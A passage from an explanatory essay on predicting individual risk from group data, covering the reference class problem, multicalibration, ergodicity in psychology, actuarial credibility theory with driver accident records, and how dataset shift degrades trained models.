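The critics pointed to the overlaps between neighbouring intervals. Imrey and Dawid narrowed the intervals without new data by assuming that the logarithm of the odds rises by the same amount from each category to the next, so that each category's estimate uses data from all the categories. Data on more offenders would narrow the intervals further. But even an extremely narrow interval would describe the average of a category, and an offender's category is partly a matter of chance, because an assessment on another day might give a different score.

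If a court had detained everyone in the four highest categories, it would have held 208 of the 618 offenders, including 114 of the 192 who became violent again. The other 94 did not become violent again, but nobody could have identified them in advance. The scores would clearly have helped to prevent violence. Imrey and Dawid acknowledge that whether this justifies detaining the 94 is a question of policy, and they take no position on how courts should use such tools. They also warn that a tool may perform better on the data used to build it than on new offenders, and that it can go out of date as the general level of violence changes.

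### The reference class problem

An estimate of one person's risk depends on which similarities we use to group that person with others. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, discuss a rodeo that 1,000 people attended, almost all without paying. Ten were former boy scouts, nine of whom had paid. Three were Canadians, two of whom had paid. Alfred was the only Canadian former boy scout there. The probability that he failed to pay is 99% when estimated from the whole audience, 10% from the scouts and 33% from the Canadians.

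(In the original version exactly ten people paid, which accidentally solves the puzzle. Nine scouts and two Canadians make eleven, so one payer must have been both, and that can only be Alfred. With eleven payers the puzzle works as intended.)

An old piece of advice is to use the most specific class for which there are reliable data. This rules out the whole audience, but it doesn't decide between the scouts and the Canadians, since neither group contains the other. Alfred is the only Canadian scout in the audience, and his outcome is what we want to know. The same difficulty arose with the three rich loan applicants, where adding features made the class so small that its default rate meant very little.

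Statistical models still depend on this choice, although they make it automatically. Imrey and Dawid note that two tools for assessing violence can put the same offender in different risk categories, and that there may be no objective reason to prefer one of them. Dawid tries to avoid this choice by starting from probabilities for individuals and working out what they imply about frequencies in groups. This does seem to give essentially unique probabilities, but only relative to a specified body of information, and usually nobody can compute them. In the divided population, 60% is the right probability for somebody who knows only the overall rate, and 0 or 100% is right for somebody who knows which people are certain to reoffend. Both sets of predictions agree with the observed frequencies.

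### Consistency with many classes at once

A lender with many customers may be able to use a model whose predictions are right on average in every class, instead of having to choose between classes. Roth and Tolbert call a model consistent with a class if its average prediction for that class is within some tolerance ε of the actual rate. A model is multicalibrated if it is consistent with every class in a chosen collection. The classes can overlap, and one of them can be "everyone to whom the model gives 20%", so multicalibration can include ordinary calibration.

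The method for achieving this comes from a 2018 paper by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues. It finds a class in the collection whose average prediction is too low or too high by more than ε, adds or subtracts the gap *g* for everyone in it, and repeats until no such class remains. If the class makes up a share μ of the population, each correction lowers the model's average squared error by μ*g*², because within the class it adds *g*² to the average squared error and removes 2*g*². The process has to stop because the squared error cannot fall below zero.

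This does not determine Alfred's probability of not having paid. One model could give him 90%, the other nine scouts about 1% each and the other two Canadians 5% each. Another could give him 0%, the other scouts about 11% each and the other Canadians 50% each. Both models are exactly right on average for the scouts and for the Canadians, and with suitable predictions for everyone else, both are also right on average for the whole audience.

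Roth and Tolbert's main claim is that such disagreements cannot affect a large share of a large population for long. If two models give different estimates for many people, those people form a new class on which to test the models. For two models of missed payments, A and B, with a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the procedure is roughly as follows.

1. Find the borrowers for whom the two predictions differ by more than 5 points. If they make up less than 5% of all borrowers, stop.
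2. Divide them into those to whom A gives the higher risk and those to whom B does, and take the larger group.
3. Compare each model's average prediction for this group with the share who actually missed a payment. The two averages differ by more than 5 points, so at least one of them is wrong by more than 2.5.
4. Correct that model's predictions for the group by the size of its error, and start again.

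For example, suppose a group contains 6% of all borrowers, and 20% of the group miss their payments. Model A's predictions for the group average 10% and model B's average 22%, so A is off by 10 points and B by 2. Adding 10 points to A's predictions for these borrowers lowers A's average squared error across all borrowers by 0.0006 and brings its predictions closer to B's.

Because every correction reduces the error, neither lender has a reason to refuse one. If the models start with an average squared error of at most 0.1, Roth and Tolbert estimate that the process takes about 800 rounds and 34,000 cases, ignoring constant factors. The number of cases does not depend on how many features the models use. This is a good answer to the worry that a lender or hospital must choose arbitrarily between equally accurate models that would treat many people differently.

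It is much less help to an individual borrower. If she is in the group above and A's estimate for her was 8%, it is now 18%, entirely because of what other people did. The change is sensible, but nobody can tell whether 18% is closer to her individual risk than 8% was. She could also be among the 5% of borrowers for whom the models' estimates may still differ. Even full agreement between the models would prove little about her. If no recorded feature separates the two kinds of people in the divided population, two models that both predict 60% for everyone will pass every test based on recorded features, though nobody's individual risk is 60%.

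The theorem also assumes that the cases are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The corrected models' predictions then agree for new people from that distribution, but if the relation between features and outcomes changes, the predictions can still agree and both be wrong. Höltgen and Williamson's two census models were trained on data from different years. Data from 2017 could bring their predictions for 2017 into agreement, but finding out which model was more accurate for 2018 would require outcomes from that year.

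### Group patterns and personal patterns

Psychologists face a related problem when they use differences between people to explain what happens within a person. *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research* (Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus, 2018) examined six studies from the United States and the Netherlands that had measured each participant many times. Five recorded moods or symptoms, and one recorded heart rate and how it varies with breathing.

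Each study's data fit in a table where each column holds one person's measurements over time and each row holds the whole group's measurements on one occasion. Fisher and colleagues calculated averages and correlations down the columns and across the rows, then compared the two sets of results. They reported that averages were similar for 14 of 15 measures, but that variation was two to four times larger within individuals than within groups.

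The result about averages is almost purely arithmetic, because in a complete table the average of the column averages equals the average of the row averages, whatever the people are like.

The "two to four times" figure compares the spread of two sets of correlations. It does not show that people vary more over time than they differ from one another. In the first American sample, which included people with anxiety or depression and healthy volunteers, the correlation between depressed mood and worry had a standard deviation of 0.22 from person to person. The correlation across the whole group had a standard deviation of 0.08 from occasion to occasion. The group correlation is steadier partly because it draws on 78 people. With four times as many people, its spread would probably fall by about half and the ratio would double, even though nobody had changed.

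Ellen Hamaker and Oisín Ryan also wrote to the journal about the study. Fisher, Jeronimus and Medaglia responded with *Reply to Hamaker and Ryan*, whose subtitle refers to "within-sample temporal instability in cross-sectional estimates". That phrase describes the spread of the group correlations well. The spread measures how much a group result changes between occasions rather than how much people differ.

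The correlation between depressed mood and worry ranged from −0.11 to 0.89 among individuals, with a standard deviation of 0.22. With about 130 answers per person, chance alone would give a standard deviation of about 0.07, or perhaps 0.13 if neighbouring answers overlapped so much that only a third of the information was left. Most of the spread therefore seems to reflect real differences between people. The average correlation was 0.40 within people and 0.71 across the group. For positive and negative mood, however, the two averages were close in four of the five comparisons.

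A relationship found by comparing people can be reversed within a single person, which is a form of Simpson's paradox. In an example that Fisher and colleagues borrow from Hamaker, fast typists tend to be experienced and make fewer mistakes than slow ones, but any given typist makes more mistakes when typing faster. *What ergodicity means for you* uses simulated data to show that processes within people can be quite independent of the differences between them.

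### Does the inference require ergodicity?

Fisher and colleagues maintain that group findings carry over to individuals only if the process is ergodic, which in psychology means stationary and the same for everyone. Adolf and Fried dispute this requirement in *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*, a 2019 letter to the same journal. They point out that many non-ergodic processes become ergodic once one accounts for how people differ or change, and they call this conditional equivalence.

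For the two fixed kinds of borrower, for example, the overall rate of 30% applies to nobody, but if the lender can record which kind each borrower is, the rates of 10% and 50% apply to every member of their respective groups. The same approach can deal with change over time. Hoekstra (2025), in *Homogeneity*, points out that a process can be nonstationary but much the same for everyone, as when infants learn to stand, or stationary but different between people, as when people's moods vary around different personal levels for a week. A researcher might allow for age in the first case and for each person's usual mood in the second.

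Adolf and Fried add that an experiment can achieve some of this through its design. If researchers assign a treatment at random, unrecorded differences between patients do not bias the comparison. The result then holds for the average patient as long as the effect is stable over time, but it need not hold for each patient. If a drug raises the chance of recovery by 20 points for half the patients and lowers it by 10 points for the other half, the average benefit is 5 points, although no patient's chance rises by that amount.

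The original paper already acknowledges part of this. It describes a continuum of cases and recommends modelling both levels and sorting people into types where they clearly differ. So the remaining disagreement is mostly about how often such adjustments succeed. Adolf and Fried are right about the logic, but their condition is hard to meet in practice, because researchers have to find the relevant differences between people and cannot tell from a single outcome per person whether any remain.

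Other evidence suggests that differences usually remain. Lundh (2023), in *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science*, describes a study that gave individuals a standard personality questionnaire repeatedly over time. The answers fall into five broad traits, the "Big Five", across a population, but within individuals they fell into two, three or four, depending on the person. Hamaker and Schuurman, who also cite a 2025 study by Golino and colleagues, conclude that such research finds some similarities across some people some of the time, but no ergodicity.

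Mistry, Branigan and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent test, reported in *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control*. More than 4,000 children and adolescents lay in a brain scanner and pressed a button to show which way an arrow pointed, except when signalled to stop. The researchers related brain activity to reaction time between participants, using each person's averages, and then within each participant over 360 trials. The associations often differed between the two analyses, and some reversed.

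The size of the sample makes this impressive, but the two analyses used slightly different measures of brain activity. The comparison between people used the difference between successful stopping and ordinary responses, while the analysis within people used changes in the signal from trial to trial. This difference could explain some of the disagreement. Many of the associations between people were also weak, with correlations as low as 0.05 included in the published maps. A single scanning session cannot show whether a person's pattern would be the same a year later.

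The same feature can raise both kinds of question for a lender. When a new applicant has a high card balance, the relation across people is the right one to use, because the lender wants to know how often applicants with such balances miss payments. If an existing customer's balance rises by $2,000, that relation may be misleading. People with high balances may generally be short of money, while this customer may spend more only when she is confident about her income. To find out, the lender would have to follow her balance and payments through several such rises, or follow many customers for long enough to see how much they differ in how their payments change when their balances rise.

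## How much a driver's past accidents say about future ones

Dawid thought that an estimate of one person's risk ought to combine that person's record with other people's, but found it far from obvious how. Car insurers have had to find a way. They know the accident rate of each class of driver quite precisely, and they have a few years of each customer's own record, which usually contains no accidents at all. Their solution, known as credibility theory, is a weighted average:

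estimate = *Z* × own frequency + (1 − *Z*) × group frequency

The weight *Z* is the credibility of the driver's own record, and it ranges from 0, where the insurer ignores the record, to 1, where it ignores the group. Statisticians call this kind of estimate shrinkage, because it pulls each person's frequency towards the group's average.

### Deriving the weight

Suppose each driver has a constant yearly accident rate, and these rates have variance τ² across drivers. A driver's yearly count varies by chance around her rate, with a variance that averages σ² across drivers. If the years are independent, averaging each driver's counts over *n* years reduces this average variance to σ²/*n*.

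The weighted average then has two sources of error. One is luck in her own record, which counts with weight *Z*. The other is the difference between her and the group, which counts with weight 1 − *Z*. The two are uncorrelated, so the expected squared error is

*Z*²σ²/*n* + (1 − *Z*)²τ²

This is smallest where its derivative is zero, which means *Z*σ²/*n* = (1 − *Z*)τ². Solving for *Z* gives

*Z* = *n*/(*n* + *k*), with *k* = σ²/τ²

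*k* is the ratio of the chance variation within one driver's record to the lasting variation between drivers. It is also the number of years of data at which a driver's own record should get half the weight in estimating her risk.

The estimate from Pólya's urn, (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2), is the same formula with a group frequency of 1/2 and a *k* of 2. That *k* was small because the lender considered every risk from 0 to 100% equally likely. Drivers' risks vary far less than that, and accidents are rare, so *k* is much larger for drivers.

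Bailey and Simon (1959), in *An Actuarial Note on the Credibility of Experience*, imagine 250,000 drivers, of whom 40% average 0.05 accidents a year, 40% average 0.10 and 20% average 0.20. The overall average is 0.10 and the variance between drivers is 0.003. Counts of rare, independent events have a variance about equal to their average, so σ² is about 0.10 and *k* is 0.10/0.003, or about 33 years.

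A driver from this group who had one accident in the last three years has a personal frequency of 0.333 accidents a year. Her *Z* is 3/36.3, or 8.3%, so her estimate is 0.083 × 0.333 + 0.917 × 0.10 = 0.119 accidents a year. For a driver with no accidents in those three years, the estimate is 0.092. The insurer should therefore expect only about 30% more accidents from the first driver than from the second.

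### Clean records in Canada

Some experts used to doubt that a year without an accident meant anything. *A Statistical Test of Significance Applied to a Sociological Problem* (1952) examined whether drivers with no accident in the previous year deserved a lower rate, and concluded that separating them from other drivers was "meaningless and ineffective" apart from a possible psychological incentive. In *Discussion of An Actuarial Note on the Credibility of Experience*, Hazam recalls a general opinion that pricing by individual driving records was unfeasible.

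Bailey and Simon tested how well a driver's past accidents predict future ones, using data from nearly every car insurer in Canada outside Saskatchewan for the policy years 1957 and 1958. The insurers had sorted cars by the number of full years since the last accident, or since the driver got a licence. The largest class, cars used for pleasure with no male driver under 25, had 3.3 million car-years and 288,000 claims.

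If a driver has a clean record, the driver's own frequency is zero, so the estimate is (1 − *Z*) times the group frequency. *Z* is therefore the fraction by which the claims of drivers with clean records fall below the group average. Drivers with at least three clean years made 8.0% fewer claims than the class average, so three years had a credibility of 8.0%. Two years had a credibility of 6.8% and one year 4.6%. Bailey and Simon measured claims per dollar of premium to allow for differences between territories. As a check, they looked at cars with an accident in the past year, which had 48% more claims than average. That implies a one-year credibility of 4.3%, close to the 4.6% from the clean records.

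A single year is therefore informative, but the second and third years added surprisingly little. If each driver's risk were constant, a one-year credibility of 4.6% would imply a *k* of about 21 years and a credibility of 12.6% for three clean years. Hazam calculates that credibility over one, two and three years should have grown in the ratio 1 : 1.91 : 2.74, but it grew in the ratio 1 : 1.48 : 1.74. In the four smaller classes, the credibility of three years was only 1.4 to 1.6 times that of one.

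Bailey and Simon attribute part of the shortfall to drivers entering and leaving the class. They think the full shortfall can be explained only if individual drivers' risks change over time, or if the distribution of risks is very skewed, with a few drivers far more accident-prone than the rest.

Skewness could do this without any change in anybody's risk. Suppose 1.1% of drivers make 0.8 claims a year for life and everyone else makes 0.079. The average is then 0.087, as in the Canadian class, and one, two and three clean years have credibilities of 4.7%, 6.9% and 8.1%. As with the former offenders, most of the high-risk people soon drop out of the clean group, and after that another clean year is weak evidence about anyone. (The formula gives the best single weight for good and bad records together, so the discount for clean records alone can depart from it.)

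### When older years count for less

Mahler (1987), in *Discussion of An Analysis of Experience Rating*, worked out what changing risks would imply. Suppose that drivers' underlying rates in successive years have a correlation of ρ, those two years apart ρ², and so on. An accident two years ago is then weaker evidence about next year than an accident last year. If *Z*₁ is the weight of last year and *Z*₂ that of the year before, the weights with the smallest expected squared error satisfy

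(1 + *k*)*Z*₁ + ρ*Z*₂ = ρ

ρ*Z*₁ + (1 + *k*)*Z*₂ = ρ²

When *k* is large, *Z*₁ is about ρ/(1 + *k*) and *Z*₂ is about ρ²/(1 + *k*), so each step back in time multiplies the weight by ρ.

Mahler fitted this model to the largest Canadian class and got a *k* of 11.1 and a ρ of 0.557. With these values, the most recent year in a three-year record gets a weight of about 4.5%, the year before it 2.3% and the oldest year 1.2%. The total weight never exceeds 9.4%, however long the record. *Credibility with Shifting Risk Parameters, Risk Heterogeneity, and Parameter Uncertainty* (Mahler 1998) measures the speed of change by its half-life, the time the correlation between years takes to fall by half. For a ρ of 0.557, this is only 14 months.

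The fit is excellent, but it uses two adjustable numbers to match three data points. Mahler acknowledges that a rival formula by Glenn Meyers, based on temporary disturbances instead of lasting changes, fits just as well. He explains the difference with the example of an old lady who drives only to church. Rain raises her risk for one Sunday, while moving to a different church permanently changes her route.

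British records suggest that drivers' risk does change, but more slowly. Munden, in *Some Analyses of Car Insurance Claim-Rates*, followed 1,009 people who had been with one insurer for at least six years. In the second year, the 110 who had claimed in their first year averaged 0.336 claims each, 2.6 times as many as the others. After the fifth year they averaged 0.178 a year, still 1.6 times as many as the others. With a half-life of 14 months, the difference would have almost disappeared by then. Munden took the steady fall in their claims as strong evidence that these drivers were improving with experience, and thought less driving was unlikely to explain all of it. However, the group was small.

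Margolin (1980), in *The Quantum Interpretation of Probability*, objects that credibility theory has only "formal solutions" when the process behind the claims changes. On this view, nobody can precisely distinguish a change in risk from a run of chance events, just as an epidemic differs only in degree from any other case of contagion. That seems right for a single driver, but an insurer can calculate the weights from correlations between years across many drivers, without knowing when any one driver's risk changed. The insurer must still assume that the yearly accident counts are weakly stationary, so that the same correlations will hold in future years.

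### Fourteen years of California accidents

The best way to measure how fast drivers' risk changes is to follow the same drivers for longer. Mahler (1991), in *The Credibility of a Single Private Passenger Driver*, used the records of 30,293 men and 23,872 women who held California licences from 1961 to 1974, which gave each driver's accidents for every year except 1964 to 1968. Mahler calculated the correlation between drivers' accident counts for every pair of years, then averaged the correlations for pairs the same number of years apart.

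For men, the correlation fell from 0.035 at a gap of one year to 0.026 at a gap of thirteen years. For women, it fell from 0.031 to 0.013 over the same range. If the fitted straight lines continued, the correlation would reach zero at a gap of 55 years for men and 25 years for women.

The correlations would be low even if nobody's risk ever changed, because accidents are so rare that chance would dominate the yearly counts. In *Bus accident record*, af Wåhlberg and Dorn (2009) criticise earlier studies of accident-proneness for ignoring this problem. Better evidence on whether drivers' risks are stable is how much the correlation falls as the gap between the years compared grows, and in California it fell slowly.

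Mahler concluded that accidents from ten or fifteen years ago deserve significant weight. For men with ten years of records, the weights range from 7.0% for the latest year to 6.4% for the oldest, and add up to 66%. When only one year of records is available, that year gets 16.8%.

These weights are much too large. With one year of data, the best weight is the correlation between one year and the next, which Mahler had measured at about 3.5% for men. The estimate of lasting differences between drivers is wrong because it treats the whole spread of their nine-year records as lasting, although much of it is luck. With the luck taken out, the same data give a *k* of about 32 years for men, not 6.2.

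Mahler's conclusion about older years still holds after the correction. With the fitted correlations, a man's ten-year record gets a total weight of about 24%, and the oldest year counts about four-fifths as much as the latest. For women, the oldest year counts a little over half as much. The average man in this sample had about 0.06 accidents a year. A man with three accidents in ten years would have an estimated rate of about 0.12, and a man with none about 0.046.

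### Fast or slow change?

| Years of record | Credibility, largest Canadian class | Credibility, California men (corrected) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6% | 3.5% |
| 2 | 6.8% | 6.6% |
| 3 | 8.0% | 9.5% |
| 10 | 9.4% (projected) | 24% |

After the correction, the two sets of records give nearly the same results for the first three years. The large gap at ten years comes from projecting the Canadian pattern far beyond the data.

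The remaining difference may be partly due to what the insurers had already taken into account. Bailey and Simon compared drivers within a class and allowed for territory, while Mahler separated the Californians only by sex. Where people live and how they use their cars probably change slowly, so removing these differences would leave those that change faster. Bailey and Simon also found that individual records added less in the narrower classes. Relative to the claim rate, the credibility of three years was 0.92 in the largest class and between 0.54 and 0.61 in the others.

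The Californians were also unusually settled, because the sample left out anyone who had not held a licence for the whole period, and new drivers' risk changes a lot. *The Accident Liability of Car Drivers* reports that British men's involvement in injury accidents per kilometre falls about sevenfold between the ages of 17–20 and about 50. But the Canadian class had no men under 25. Mahler had also pointed out in 1987 that including beginners makes long clean records look more informative than they are, because only people who have driven for at least three years can have three clean years. Without the beginners, the Canadian credibilities would probably have levelled off even sooner.

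Another difference is that the Canadian records tracked cars, while the Californian ones tracked drivers. A car's risk can change suddenly if a different family member starts driving it.

A small group of terrible drivers is a less convincing explanation, at least in California. *The Distribution of Automobile Accidents* (Venezian, 1990) gives figures for 30,293 men from 1969 to 1974, of whom only 93 had four or more accidents. If 1.1% of the men had averaged 0.8 accidents a year, that group alone should have included about 235 men with four or more, or about 140 after allowing for California's lower accident rate. However, the worst drivers may have lost their licences and so dropped out of the sample.

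Venezian also tested directly whether drivers' risks relative to one another stayed constant. The California data did not rule this out, but data on about 2.7 million drivers in North Carolina clearly did. Risks therefore change, but a sample that large can reveal changes too slow to matter much for insurance prices. The California study is the better guide to how fast established drivers' risks change, because it observed the same people over fourteen years. The Canadian estimate infers the speed from the credibilities of one, two and three clean years, which could also be explained in other ways.

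Drivers' risks can also change even if they drive just as well as before. Venezian roughly estimates that differences in mileage account for at least a quarter of the variance in accident rates between drivers, and a new job can change someone's mileage immediately. An insurer need not care whether a customer has accidents because of carelessness or long commutes, but a government deciding whether to take away licences should. After a driver loses a licence, someone else may end up driving the same miles.

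Even a long record is of little use for predicting one driver's accidents. An insurer that knew the exact accident rate of every man in the California sample could explain only about 3.5% of the variation in their accidents next year, and ten years of records would explain less than 1%. The information is still valuable across thousands of policies. The textbook chapter *Bonus-Malus* describes the number of past claims as often the most relevant variable for predicting future ones, and France requires insurers to adjust premiums for it. But even with ten years of a man's accidents, an estimate of his accident rate should give the group average about three-quarters of the weight.

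### Measuring the driving itself

Insurers can also collect evidence that accumulates faster than accident records. Telematics devices in cars and phones record speed, braking and other details of each trip. A driver might brake hard several times a week, while the average man in the California sample had an accident about once every sixteen years.

Suppose that drivers brake hard 100 times a year on average, and that their braking rates vary as much, relative to the average, as the California men's accident rates did. If the events are independent, *k* for braking is about six days. After eight weeks, a driver's own record should get 90% of the weight in an estimate of her braking rate. Hard braking probably comes in clusters, on bad roads or in heavy traffic, so the real *k* would be longer, but still far shorter than for accidents.

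Braking rates are useful to the insurer only insofar as they predict accidents. If braking rates and accident rates had a correlation of 0.5 across drivers, even a perfectly measured braking rate would account for only a quarter of the lasting differences in accident risk. An insurer needs about ten years of accident records to learn that much, so learning it from two months of braking data would be a great improvement. But the insurer would still need the accident records of many other drivers to find out how braking and accidents are related.

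*Data Mining of Telematics Data* (2023) reports that most researchers who combine driving measurements with the usual pricing features put both in one model, while others use the measurements to correct the price from an existing model. In 2019, Denuit and colleagues extended credibility theory to model driving measurements and claims together, so that an insurer can revise a customer's expected claims as the driving data come in.

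*Assessing driving risk through unsupervised detection of anomalies* (2025) uses telematics data alone, with no information about the driver or the car. Its model uses the raw measurements of each trip to learn what normal driving looks like, and flags departures from it. The model makes no assumptions about accident probabilities, so an insurer would still have to establish how much more often drivers with unusual trips have accidents.

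According to *Data Mining of Telematics Data*, a common weakness in this research is that the period of observed driving does not match the policy period. An insurer that monitors a driver for three months and then sets a price for the year has to assume that she will drive much the same way for the other nine. She may not, especially if she drove carefully because she was being monitored.

Even with many measurements, past data predict future risk imperfectly if the risk can change. In *A Markov Chain Model of Shifting Risk Parameters*, Mahler (1997) describes a game in which one person rolls identical dice of an unknown type (four, six or eight sides), and another sometimes swaps them for a different type between rolls. In predicting the next roll, the total weight on past rolls levels off at 28% with a single die. With 1,000 dice it reaches 75%, nearly all of it on the latest roll, which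 identifies the current dice almost perfectly. But the dice may be swapped before the next roll. Similarly, an insurer with plenty of telematics data should rely mainly on the last few months of driving, while one that has only accident records needs the older years too.

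## What happens to a trained model when behaviour changes

A trained model gives the same features the same score until someone retrains it, whereas an insurer that revises a driver's estimate every year can let old accidents count for less. A lender that trained a model on borrowers from 2019 and still uses it in 2023 is assuming that the patterns of 2019 still hold.

If behaviour changes after a model is trained, the model's calibration can fail, so that many more or many fewer than 20% of the people given a 20% risk have the outcome. Its ranking accuracy can also fall, so that the people with the highest scores are no longer those most at risk. Ranking accuracy is usually measured by the AUC (area under the curve), often called the c-statistic in medical research. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen person who had the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person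 who did not. Random scores have an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking has an AUC of 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so if a lender halved every borrower's score, the probabilities would be badly wrong but the AUC would be the same.

### Different people, same relation

Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University on why data-mining projects fail distinguish three kinds of change. In covariate shift, the mix of features P(*X*) changes while the relation P(*Y* | *X*) stays the same. For example, if a lender starts advertising to students, its applicants will be younger and have shorter credit records, but people with any given features will default as often as before.

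If the model's probability was right for every combination of features, it is still right for the new applicants. But most models are approximations that fit best where most of the training data lie. If the true relation between age and default is curved, a straight line fitted to borrowers in their forties may give students the wrong scores, even though nobody's behaviour has changed.

Ranking accuracy can fall even if every score is exactly right. Suppose half of all applicants have a 5% risk of default, the other half have a 35% risk, and the model assigns each applicant the correct risk. Its AUC is 0.73. If nine in ten applicants later belong to the 5% group, the AUC drops to 0.68, because most defaulters now come from that group and have the same score as its non-defaulters.

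*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) explains that people are harder to rank by risk when they are more alike. It cites a study of 104 cardiovascular disease models in which the median AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.64 when the models were tested on new patients. After adjustment for differences in patient characteristics it was 0.68, so about a third of the fall came from the new patients being more alike.

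A lender that knows how its applicants have changed can retrain its model on the old data, weighting each case by how common its features are now divided by how common they were then. The method is risky when a group that is common now was rare in the old data. If students made up 1% of 1,000 old borrowers and make up 30% of applicants now, ten people carry 30% of the total weight.

### The same features, a rarer outcome

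In prior probability shift, also called label shift, the outcome becomes more or less common, but the records of people who have it look the same as before, and so do the records of people who don't.

Suppose a lender trained a model on 1,000 people, of whom 200 had the outcome. The model gave 50 of the 1,000 a score of 40%, and 20 of those had the outcome, so the score was accurate. The score went to 10% of the people with the outcome (20 of 200) and 3.75% of the people without it (30 of 800).

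The lender now uses the model on another 1,000 people, of whom only 100 will have the outcome. The model gives a score of 40% to 10 of those 100 people (10%) and to about 34 of the other 900 (3.75%). Of these 44 people, 10 will have the outcome, so their score should now be about 23%.

The general rule uses odds, meaning the probability of the outcome divided by the probability of its absence. If the outcome's frequency changes from π to π′, then

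new odds = old odds × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)]

Here the multiplier is (1/9)/(1/4), or 4/9. A score of 40% has odds of 2/3, and multiplying by 4/9 gives new odds of 8/27, which is a probability of 8/35, or 22.9%. A score of 20% falls by half to 10%, but 60% falls only to 40% and 80% only to 64%, so halving every score would be wrong even though the outcome is half as common.

Multiplying everyone's odds by the same number doesn't change their ranking. The AUC also stays the same, because it compares the scores of people with the outcome to the scores of people without it, and neither set of scores has changed. But any decision that depends on a fixed cut-off has to change. A lender that refuses applicants with a risk above 30% should now accept someone with a score of 40%, because that person's actual risk is no longer above 30%.

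This is the easiest kind of change to repair, because the lender only needs to know the new frequency. In a logistic regression, which adds up the effects of the features to get the logarithm of the odds, the lender adds ln(4/9), or −0.81, to the constant term, called the intercept. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, which predicts coronary aneurysms in children with Kawasaki disease, used this type of correction for a difference between places. Aneurysms occurred in 2.4% of patients in Suzhou and 9.7% in Fuzhou.

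The assumption behind the repair suits a disease that becomes rarer while its symptoms stay the same. It fits loan defaults less well, because whatever reduces them, such as falling unemployment, usually helps some borrowers more than others.

### A different relation between features and outcome

Suppose a model gives a 30% risk both to a taxi driver who has always paid on time and to a civil servant with several late payments. Then a travel ban puts most taxi drivers out of work. The driver's risk rises to 60%, while the civil servant's stays at 30%. This change in P(*Y* | *X*) is called concept drift.

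Rescaling the scores cannot repair the model, because any formula that uses only the old score gives the driver and the civil servant the same new score, even though their risks now differ. The ranking is also wrong, because another civil servant with a score of 40% still ranks as riskier than the driver, although her risk is now lower than his. The lender has to learn the new relation between borrowers' characteristics and their risk from new outcomes.

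The three kinds of change overlap. When an outcome becomes rarer and nothing else changes, P(*Y* | *X*) changes too, but everyone's odds change by the same factor. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) uses "label shift" for any change in how common the outcome is, and notes that the different kinds of drift usually occur together. So a lender that sees defaults fall from 20% to 10% can multiply the odds by 4/9, but it also has to check whether taxi drivers, civil servants and other groups default at the adjusted rates.

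### Random and temporal splits

Splitting data at random into training and test sets hides a change in behaviour. Suppose borrowers with a certain record defaulted at a rate of 20% in 2021 and 10% in 2022, and the lender has data on equal numbers from each year. The model learns a rate of 15%. The test data come from the same two years and also have a rate of about 15%, so the model looks well calibrated. If the rate stays at 10% in 2023, the model's predictions will be one and a half times the actual rate.

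In a temporal split, the lender trains the model on 2021 and tests it on 2022. The model predicts 20% but the test data show 10%, so the lender can see the problem. Cross-validation repeats a random split many times, but the Carnegie Mellon notes warn that doing this within one data set won't detect this kind of change.

*Development and Validation of a Machine Learning-Based Prediction Model for Illness Uncertainty* tests a model at a single institution, both on patients set aside at random and on patients from a later period. The model predicts which cancer patients will feel uncertain about their illness. Its AUC was 0.724 for the random group and 0.663 for the later group. It was also miscalibrated for the later group, mainly because it underestimated risk for low- to moderate-risk patients.

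Holzinger and Colletti divide the data into periods, train a model on everything up to the end of each period, and test every model on every period. They call the square table of results a temporal drift matrix. It shows how performance changes as the gap between training and testing grows.

One task was to tell the sex of American high-school seniors from 37,921 portraits taken between 1905 and 2013, a period in which hairstyles and clothes changed a great deal. The others used product reviews and summaries of scientific papers. Across the three tasks, models that relied on small, highly informative details were the most accurate within their own period but lost accuracy fastest afterwards. Models built on general-purpose systems already trained on other data were less accurate at first and declined more slowly. Photographs and reviews are not personal risks, but the result is a warning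 that lenders who choose a model by its performance on a random split may pick the one that loses accuracy fastest.

A temporal split also has to allow for the time it takes to observe an outcome. If the outcome is default within two years, a lender that trains a model at the start of 2022 can use only borrowers it scored before 2020. The gap between the newest training cases and the people the lender wants to score is therefore always at least as long as the prediction period.

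A model that passes a temporal test may still predict poorly after the next change, since the test covers only the changes that happened between the two periods. Poor performance in a later period doesn't prove that there was drift. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, found most life outcomes hard to predict even when the training and test data came from the same cohort and period. Measuring the effect of drift requires comparing the temporal split with a random split of similar data.

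### Predicting arrests for people born later

*Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement* (Montana, Nagin and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when a model trained on one cohort is used on a later one. The data covered 1,057 people from a study that began with a representative sample of Chicago children in the mid-1990s. The older cohort was born between 1979 and 1988, and the younger one in the mid-1990s.

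Researchers trained models on the older of two cohorts to predict whether a person would be arrested between the ages of 17 and 24. One model used six well-known risk factors: sex, race, self-control, family poverty, and the caregiver's marital status and immigrant status. Another used 35 features, including the family's income and the neighbourhood's crime rate. The researchers had measured these features at about the same ages in both cohorts.

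| | Model with 6 features | Model with 35 features |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, older cohort | 0.726 | 0.730 |
| AUC, younger cohort | 0.669 | 0.712 |
| Calibration slope, older cohort | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Calibration slope, younger cohort | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Over-prediction for the younger cohort | 89% | 56% |

The calibration slope here is the multiplier that brings the predictions closest to the actual arrest rates. With a slope of 0.53, a predicted risk of 40% corresponds to an arrest rate of about 21%, close to the 23% in the example where the outcome became half as common.

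Arrests had become much rarer. In Chicago, the major types of arrest fell by at least two-thirds between the 1990s and recent years. But if that had been the only change, the AUCs would have stayed the same, apart from chance variation.

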